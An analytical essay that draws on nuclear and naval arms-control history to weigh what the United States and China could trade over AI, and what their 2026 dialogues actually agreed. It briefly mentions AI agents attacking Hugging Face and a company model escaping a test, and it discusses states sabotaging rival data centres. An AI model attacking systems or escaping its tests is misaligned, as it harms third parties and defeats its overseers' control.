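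The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its size. None of the eight members present wanted to give its development high priority. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did.

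The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to make the renunciation conditional. They suggested that the president invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge not to proceed" with such weapons. The pledge needed no inspectors, because nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and other countries could probably detect the explosion from outside, as the United States had just done with the first Soviet atomic bomb. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its stockpile of atomic bombs.

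Stimson's offer was based on the assumption that one side was ahead and that both knew it. In 1949 no one knew who was ahead on the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller wrote in October that Soviet progress seemed at least as fast as American. He added that if the Russians demonstrated the weapon first, "our situation will be hopeless." The committee's majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade. The estimates were as far apart as those of 1945, but the United States had no hydrogen bomb of its own to compare Soviet progress with.

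The United States did not even have a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. According to the historians Galison and Bernstein, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated in 1950 that the fusion reaction in Teller's design would die out. That November the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs, because both needed the same scarce reactor capacity. The United States would have given up very little by signing a pledge then.

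### The question Truman was asked

On 31 January 1950, Truman decided in a seven-minute meeting to pursue the hydrogen bomb. He asked his three advisers whether the Russians could build it, they nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already told him it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon.

McGeorge Bundy, who later studied the decision for The New York Review of Books, thought Truman chose correctly between his two options, which were to abstain alone or to build the bomb as fast as possible. But Bundy found no sign that anyone had shown the president a third option. He outlined one himself, based on Fermi and Rabi's pledge. The two governments would have agreed not to test any thermonuclear device large enough to leave traces in the international atmosphere. Both could have continued theoretical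 work, and neither would have had to admit foreigners to its territory.

Bundy blamed secrecy for much of the neglect. The committee's members did not lobby for their report, while supporters of the bomb wrote directly to the president. The failure of the 1946 talks was also an obstacle. Oppenheimer warned George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, that any plan less binding than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. The United States had asked for very intrusive controls when it had a monopoly, and officials now found it hard to ask for less intrusive ones, even though those might have been enough.

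It is far from clear that Stalin would have agreed. Bundy did not claim that he would, and the little evidence from the Soviet side suggests that its government never hesitated. Oppenheimer and the majority hoped that American restraint would encourage Soviet restraint, but Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, could not see why it should, and Bundy thought they never gave a solid reason. Fermi and Rabi's version did not depend on that hope, because a Soviet refusal would have released the United States from its side of the bargain.

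The more serious worry was that Moscow would sign, work in secret and test first. Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, later compared the two programmes and concluded that the United States could safely have waited until the first Soviet thermonuclear test. It would still have had time to catch up, he argued, and its much larger fission stockpile would have protected it meanwhile. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought waiting was politically unrealistic, because an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have badly damaged any president who had held back alone. A government may therefore be unable to admit to its voters that it is a few months behind, even if the lag is militarily tolerable.

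### The attempt to postpone the first test

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better design, which used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. This made the hydrogen bomb look practical and fairly cheap. Some physicists who had opposed it then joined the work, including Hans Bethe, who had always said he would help if the Russians might build one first.

The government scheduled a full-scale test, called Mike, for the autumn of 1952. That spring Acheson convened a panel to consider long-term arms control. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the consultants at its meeting on 6 May. Bundy was the panel's secretary.

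The panel surprised Acheson by trying to stop the test. Its members argued, as Fermi and Rabi had, that neither country could develop the weapon without testing. They thought a Soviet–American ban might still be possible if the United States held off. Bush pressed the point privately with Acheson, but the panel found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the weapon and the political power they expected from it.

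By then even a proposal for a short delay failed. Galison and Bernstein write that Truman tried to move the test from just before the presidential election to just after it, but gave up when advisers told him this would be wasteful. In Bundy's account, Truman rejected the same suggestion because he did not want politics to affect national security. The test, Mike, went ahead on 1 November.

Timing was part of the panel's difficulty. In 1949 the United States would have been giving up an idea that might never work, but by 1952 the device was nearly ready to fire. The American lead was now real, but Moscow had not seen it, and the obvious way to prove it was to carry out the test the panel wanted to prevent. A government that wants to bargain over an AI model before building it would face the same problem, since neither side can be sure what the model will do until someone has trained it.

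### How far ahead was the United States?

The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced on 8 August 1953 that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device four days later, according to the Nuclear Museum. This was nine months after the American Mike test, about as long as some estimates of the present US–China gap in AI.

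The two devices were very different, however. Mike was the size of a house and produced an explosion of several megatons, a megaton being equal to a million tons of TNT. The Soviet device produced about 0.4 megatons, and its design limited how much fusion fuel it could hold. But it was small enough to drop from an aircraft, as *The Soviet Response*, a short history of the Soviet programme, points out. The length of the American lead therefore depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb:

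| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test to ignite fusion fuel | May 1951 | August 1953 | US ahead by 27 months |
| First test of a thermonuclear device | November 1952 | August 1953 | US ahead by 9 months |
| First thermonuclear bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 | August 1953 | USSR ahead by about 7 months |
| First true hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 | November 1955 | US ahead by 20 months |
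| First multi-megaton design to work | November 1952 | November 1955 | US ahead by 3 years |

Historians now tend to date the first Soviet "superbomb" to 1955 rather than 1953. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a note on the Soviet tests of the 1950s, supports York's finding that the 1953 device was not a superbomb. The superbomb tested in November 1955 exploded with a force of 1.6 megatons. Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Sakharov's turning point* that its makers had designed it for three megatons and deliberately tested it at about half strength.

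The Soviet lead in the third row was also less important than it sounds. Two weeks after Mike, the United States exploded a pure fission bomb that was forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima and more powerful than the device the Soviets tested the following August.

American officials did not believe they were two or three years ahead. Lewis Strauss, the first commissioner to call for a crash programme, wrote a month after Mike that the test did not mean "that we enjoy any lead time". He cited Soviet espionage, especially by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) had already disputed the claim that the Soviets could have developed a usable weapon from what Fuchs told them in 1946. After the Soviet test, even Rabi, who had wanted the pledge, warned that the Soviets might soon be equal or ahead.

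Washington therefore had a longer lead than it thought and never tried to use that lead in bargaining. Officials' belief that the two sides were nearly equal was enough to make them race. If that is typical, measuring the AI gap better would help talks only if the people in charge believed the result. Qian's complaint about the American debate suggests that they often don't.

### From a missed ban to a partial one

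In a Pacific test in March 1954, the first American hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry exploded with nearly twice the expected force. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The protests that followed worried President Eisenhower, who told his advisers in May that the world might go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, seriously considered proposing a moratorium on tests to the Soviet Union. Strauss opposed it, as did the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs, and Eisenhower reluctantly dropped the idea in June. The Soviet Union was then still 17 months from its own true hydrogen bomb, so a moratorium might have preserved the American advantage. That would have made the moratorium attractive to Washington and probably hard for Moscow to accept, much like the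 halt Stimson proposed in 1945.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. Bundy noted that this treaty had lasted almost twenty years without inspection, which is evidence that Fermi and Rabi's method of checking could work. But by 1963 both countries had the hydrogen bomb. The treaty banned the kind of test that each could detect from outside and left them free to continue underground. A ban on all tests would have required inspectors on each other's soil. According to Bundy, the two countries first accepted the principle of such inspections in a 1974 treaty, which the United States had still not ratified when he wrote in 1982.

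### Battleships and missiles

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is the best example of a country trading away a lead. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened it by offering to scrap American battleships, including some still under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The United States did not yet have the strongest fleet, but it had the money and shipyards to outbuild both rivals if the talks failed. The conference settled on fixed ratios, with equal battleship fleets for the United States and Britain and a smaller one for Japan.

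Hughes was offering to give up future ships more than present superiority, and the other powers could see that the United States would build those ships if they refused. The American advantage in chips is somewhat similar, because it determines how much each country can build next. But warships take years to build, whereas an AI company can use extra chips to produce a better model within months. The naval powers also kept competing in types of ship that the ratios did not cover.

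In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, which the United States accepted because it had other advantages, including more long-range bombers and a lead in fitting several warheads to one missile. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed at the same time, both countries gave up nationwide missile defences.

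SALT I is a more useful precedent for near-equals than the offer of 1945, because the two governments did not have to agree on who was ahead overall. Each compared different parts of the two arsenals and could tell its own public that it had done well. The US and China could in principle do the same, since the US has more chips and China is stronger in manufacturing. However, critics in Washington attacked SALT I's unequal limits as a concession.

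SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each. The United States had begun testing MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can strike separate targets, in 1968, well before the Soviet Union. The talks produced no ban on them because Washington's proposal depended on inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse, and because American leaders were reluctant to give up a weapon in which they led. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs too, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

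In this case the United States chose to keep a short lead rather than bargain it away, and lost it within years. The choice was not irrational, because American planners valued the extra warheads while they had them. But the Soviet Union ended up with a weapon that threatened American missile silos. A ban early in the testing would have prevented that if both sides had obeyed it.

### Can anyone count AI?

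The main objection to these precedents is that inspectors and satellites can count ships and missile launchers, but no one can count what an AI model is able to do. A company can copy a model in minutes, and its abilities may not be obvious even to its maker. The objection hurts some of the cases much more than others:

| Case | What happened to the lead | What the other side could observe | Force of the objection |
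|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921–22 | The United States traded its ability to outbuild | Nearly every large ship | Strong |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Each side kept different advantages | Launchers and large radars, from satellites | Strong for models, weaker for data centres |
| MIRVs, 1968–75 | The United States kept it and lost it | Flight tests, but not the warheads inside a missile | Moderate |
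| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–55 | The United States kept it and lost it | Large test explosions | Moderate |

Battleships are the worst match for AI. A treaty could limit them by number and size because battleships of the same size were roughly equally useful, and a navy could not build one in secret. AI models of the same size can differ greatly in ability, so limiting their number or size would do little to limit what they can do.

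The objection is weaker against SALT I than it first appears, because the treaty limited launchers, which satellites could see, as a rough substitute for limiting military power itself. Large data centres could play a similar part in an AI agreement. MIRVs show how such limits can be circumvented. Each side obeyed the limit on launchers but put more warheads on them, and AI companies could likewise get more capability from a fixed number of chips by improving their methods.

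MIRVs and hydrogen bombs resemble AI more closely, because governments could not simply count what mattered. In both cases, the best opportunity was to ban a step that developers could not skip and outsiders could observe, which was a flight test for MIRVs and a large explosion for the hydrogen bomb.

The nearest equivalent in AI to a nuclear test is a very large training run. A developer needs one to build a new frontier model, and it uses a great deal of electricity and many chips. But it leaves nothing like fallout for another country to collect, and from outside it may look the same as ordinary commercial use. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because countries could do much of the checking by detecting a test's physical effects. An AI pledge would need people or monitoring equipment inside data centres, which could expose secrets, a problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

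Emery-Xu and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if counting were easy. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The hydrogen bomb had a substitute in 1949, since the United States already had a large stock of fission bombs. The advisers who wanted to renounce the new weapon also recommended looking into higher production of bomb material and making atomic weapons for the battlefield, but Truman still went ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

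Existing AI models might serve as a substitute in the same way. If two rival governments agreed not to train much stronger models, each would keep the ones it had. A limit on the next generation is therefore easier to accept than a ban on military AI, provided neither side thinks the next generation will make current models useless.

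## What could near-equals exchange, and what have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The United States could offer China six things in a bargain over AI: advanced chips, access to its best models, methods for testing and controlling models, a share of the economic benefits, restraint in developing stronger AI, and a promise not to sabotage Chinese projects. China could offer most of these in return. Some are worth little to a country that will have the same thing within months, while others are easier to trade between near-equals than between a leader and a distant follower. In 2026 the two governments traded almost none of them. They agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious incidents. The American Treasury Secretary says they also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions.

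### Chips that are no longer new

Chips keep their value best, because China is years behind in making them. But an offer of chips can be generous or nearly worthless, depending on which chips are offered and when. ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reported that Trump, during a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, told Fox News he would let Nvidia sell its current Blackwell chips to China if he were still in office "in two years or three years", because "they'll have something else" by then. He had so far allowed sales only of the older H200, which he described as "sort of semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

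An offer like this is designed to preserve the American lead, since China would get each generation of chips only after American companies had moved on to the next. Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in quantity around the start of 2025, so they would be roughly four or five years old when China could buy them. If Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, as Epoch AI expects, Huawei would already be making comparable chips by then. China would therefore gain little in chip quality, but it would still benefit if it could buy far more chips than Huawei could produce.

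Beijing has already turned down a similar deal. Nvidia said that same week that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China because of Beijing's import restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and thought the Chinese were probably many years behind in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right about the delay, China is giving up a lot for independence, though a country that expects its supplier to cut it off again may still think this worthwhile.

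Trump seemed to see part of the problem when he told reporters on 20 November that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That is an argument for selling good chips early, while sales might still take customers from Huawei. But he wanted to sell only "older chips", and said he would accept selling none.

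His remark about Blackwells was not a firm offer either. He asked for nothing in return, and his term ends in January 2029, so most of the period he mentioned would fall under his successor. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren were trying to get a bill blocking Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months into the annual defence package. In early December, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported that Trump had promoted Nvidia's next chips and said China should not have access to the technology.

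### What free models do to the price

Customers won't pay much for access to a model if a free one is nearly as good. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by about four months. If Washington let American companies sell their newest models in China, Chinese customers would therefore have each one for about four months before a free model, probably a Chinese one, matched it.

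China can't bargain with access to its open-weight models either. Anyone can download the models Z.ai and DeepSeek have released, so the companies can't offer Americans access in exchange for something, and Beijing can't threaten to take the models away.

A few restricted American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, are still scarce, but Washington would be unlikely to sell China a model so good at breaking into computers. It could more safely use such a model to look for flaws in software that both countries run and share the fixes. Fixing those flaws would stop everyone, including the United States, from exploiting them.

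Access also makes distillation easier. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation already halves the American lead, selling access would reduce that lead further.

China could make a more valuable offer by promising not to publish the weights of its most dangerous models. Published weights reach criminals and third countries as well as Americans. The promise would make Chinese companies less appealing, so they would presumably want chips or something similar in exchange. The two governments would then trade different kinds of advantages, as Washington and Moscow did in SALT I.

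### Methods that both sides need

Methods for testing and controlling AI keep almost all their value when the gap is narrow, and may gain some. Unlike a country four years behind, which would have no models that needed the latest safety tests, a country seven months behind will need them almost at once. An accident with one of its models could do damage far beyond its borders.

CAISI could explain to Chinese officials its methods for writing and scoring a test like PortBench while keeping the questions secret. Other methods are harder to share safely. An explanation of how a tester gets a model to find a flaw in a browser is partly an explanation of how to attack the browser, and techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful as a product and as a weapon.

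### Promising to share the winnings

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the leader to offer its rival a share of the benefits of AI. That offer is weak when the rival can produce most of the same benefits itself a few months later. It becomes attractive again if both sides believe that one of them will eventually get far ahead but don't know which.

Suppose the winner of the race will gain benefits worth 100 and the loser will gain nothing. The two governments consider agreeing in advance that the winner will give the loser 30.

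| A side's chance of winning | Expected benefit without the deal | Expected benefit with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 66 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 34 |

A side with a 90 percent chance of winning would give up 24 on average, so it would want something large in return. A side with an even chance would give up nothing on average and would avoid the worst outcome, since it would get 30 even if it lost. Near-equals can therefore insure each other in a way that a clear leader and a distant follower cannot.

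The weakness of such a promise is the commitment problem. Once one side has won, it has no reason to keep its promise, and if AI has given it a decisive military advantage, nobody can force it to. Each side would therefore have to back its promise by handing something over before either had won.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest one way to do this in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They think disarmament is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI loses cures, scientific discoveries and wealth along with the weapons.

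But an AI model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its best model. If both sides always did this, neither could win the race. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a country could keep a better model secret and share an inferior one. They propose making a jointly owned laboratory the best in the world, so that each government knows it has the best model available.

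The laboratory would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading company from each country. In the proposal's example, OpenAI and DeepSeek become OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would train a single base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions suited to each country's politics and values. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power used to run models, because a country with 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model would still be at its rival's mercy.

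A narrow gap makes the merger easier to imagine. If China were four years behind, it would have little to teach the United States, but DeepSeek's engineers have already produced methods that others use. Each government would also give up less by merging, because neither is assured of winning the race alone.

Dividing the computing power would be much harder. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 10 percent, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the capacity used to run models is distributed in similar proportions, an equal division would give each country 41 percent of the world total, and the United States would hand over more than two-fifths of what it has. Although the plan looks like a partnership of equals, that clause would require the leading country to offer more than Stimson proposed.

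The joint laboratory wouldn't solve the secrecy problem either, because a government could keep a second laboratory at home and give it everything its researchers learned at the joint one. Goldstein and Salib assume the joint laboratory would have too much talent and computing power for that to work. But American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and a joint laboratory would have to outspend or absorb them to stay ahead. The proposal is most useful for showing how much equal access to AI would require.

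### Promises to hold back

Near-equals can agree on fairly even terms to limit AI development, but only if they can catch violations within weeks. No inspection system can do this yet.

A promise not to sabotage the other side's AI depends on a different calculation, set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper argues that a state that came close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to disable its project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. Because each great power can do this to the others, the paper argues, none can safely bid for dominance. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured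 destruction.

On this view, the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, so no government would give it up for nothing. A government might promise not to attack its rival's data centres if the rival promised not to seek dominance and let outsiders see enough to check that it was keeping its word.

A narrow gap makes the threat behind this bargain more even, because either side might fall behind and need to use it. It also makes the threat harder to time. When the lead is short and estimates of it vary, a worried government can't easily tell an ordinary release from a bid for dominance, and if it acts too early, it may start the war it was trying to avoid. Goldstein and Salib note that experts still dispute whether a country could disable a rival's AI without setting off a full-scale war.

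Accidents make this worse. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese data centre instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington was behind it. A reliable way to explain such an event would help both governments, whichever was ahead, and they have agreed to something close to this.

### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the aim of the whole relationship as "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

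The two countries had held one round of AI talks under Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while China treated them more as a way to steady relations in general, as earlier climate talks had done.

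In 2026 trade negotiators took over much of the coordination. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a working routine. They also expected the change to tie AI talks more closely to the dispute over export controls. That could make it easier to exchange one kind of advantage for another, but a quarrel over chips or tariffs could also hold up talks about safety.

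Bessent was to lead the American side at talks planned for mid-September. Chen (2026) wrote in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. When two rivals are nearly level, even a proposal to talk can look like an admission of weakness. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and pointed out that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026).

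Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the American text, and the Chinese text appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
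| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

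The White House also announced that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese list used "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the White House uses its term for the whole technology, so the two texts describe the same commitments.

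Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. This omission matters because private companies will usually be the first to know that something has gone wrong. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and it may not want to report that a company's secret model has escaped from a test.

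The summit also showed how differently the two leaders see the relationship. Xi told Trump that in AI the countries should draw on each other's strengths rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, which was a polite objection to export controls. The governments had added "respect" to May's "fairness and reciprocity". Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, explained that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a supplement called China Watch. By that definition, both Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible" and American policy on chips are unfair.

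Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He warned that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to rented chips.

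Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour by Ng's account. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always stays under human control. It also reports that two Chinese ministries had objected to the new chip rule.

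Bessent disclosed the most specific result a day later on CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the agreement covered the launch of a "major military operation".

These are different promises. If a general orders an attack and AI-controlled drones then choose their own targets, the attack would violate a rule that humans take part in any military decision, but not a rule that a human must launch each major operation. The narrower rule is easier to keep, and it doesn't cover most of what armed forces are likely to use AI for.

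Outsiders cannot tell which version the presidents meant. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. Commanders would then make very few decisions themselves, despite being involved in all of them.

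Even so, the understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

### Guardrails for two

In his speech to the Shenzhen summit, Trump told other Pacific leaders that Americans had just invented super intelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He called it "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

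The two statements can be reconciled, because Trump objects to rules written by many countries but is more willing to make a deal with one powerful rival. Stimson also preferred to deal directly with one rival in 1945, but he knew what he wanted the Russians to promise.

Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly shown much enthusiasm for slowing down. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay, and Chinese commentators expect American restrictions to make China more self-sufficient. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using.

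The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where AI safety could easily come second to trade disputes. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is tariffs, including the fate of a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Beijing was also considering countermeasures against the chip rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was to end in late November.

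### What kind of bargain is this?

By early December the two governments had announced very little on the six items:

| Item | What they had announced |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No deal; the United States had tightened its rules and licensed H200 sales had stopped |
| Access to the best models | No deal |
| Testing and control methods | A dialogue, in which Bessent expected an exchange of practices |
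| Economic benefits of AI | No deal on sharing them |
| Restraint in development | "Joint guardrails", with no content so far |
| Restraint from sabotage | No promise, but a channel for explaining incidents |

Both countries have taken on the same duties to inform and consult each other. Neither has made the kind of offer a country in the lead might make, and the agreements don't limit how capable an AI either country may build.

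Perhaps near-equals can't do much better. A government can warn its rival about an accident without weakening its own position, and it loses little if the rival fails to do the same. Limiting its own capability is much riskier. If Powell is right about commitment, or Coe and Vaynman are right about inspection, we should expect close rivals to agree on hotlines and avoid limits.

The events of 2026 fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Biden and Xi reached the same kind of limited agreement in 2024, when the American lead was larger. Trump has resisted limits because he wants to win and dislikes regulation, and he would probably be no more willing to accept them with a three-year lead. The narrow gap may rule out a stronger agreement, but neither government has tried hard enough to reach one for us to know.

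On a more hopeful view, larger agreements begin with a channel and a dialogue. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought September's steps mattered because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Some have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments the previous autumn, probably did more than the hotline to bring about the treaty.

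According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise next steps. Trade negotiators can bargain over tariffs, chips and minerals, but to define an incident or judge whether the other side's warning was true, they would need help from people who test models.
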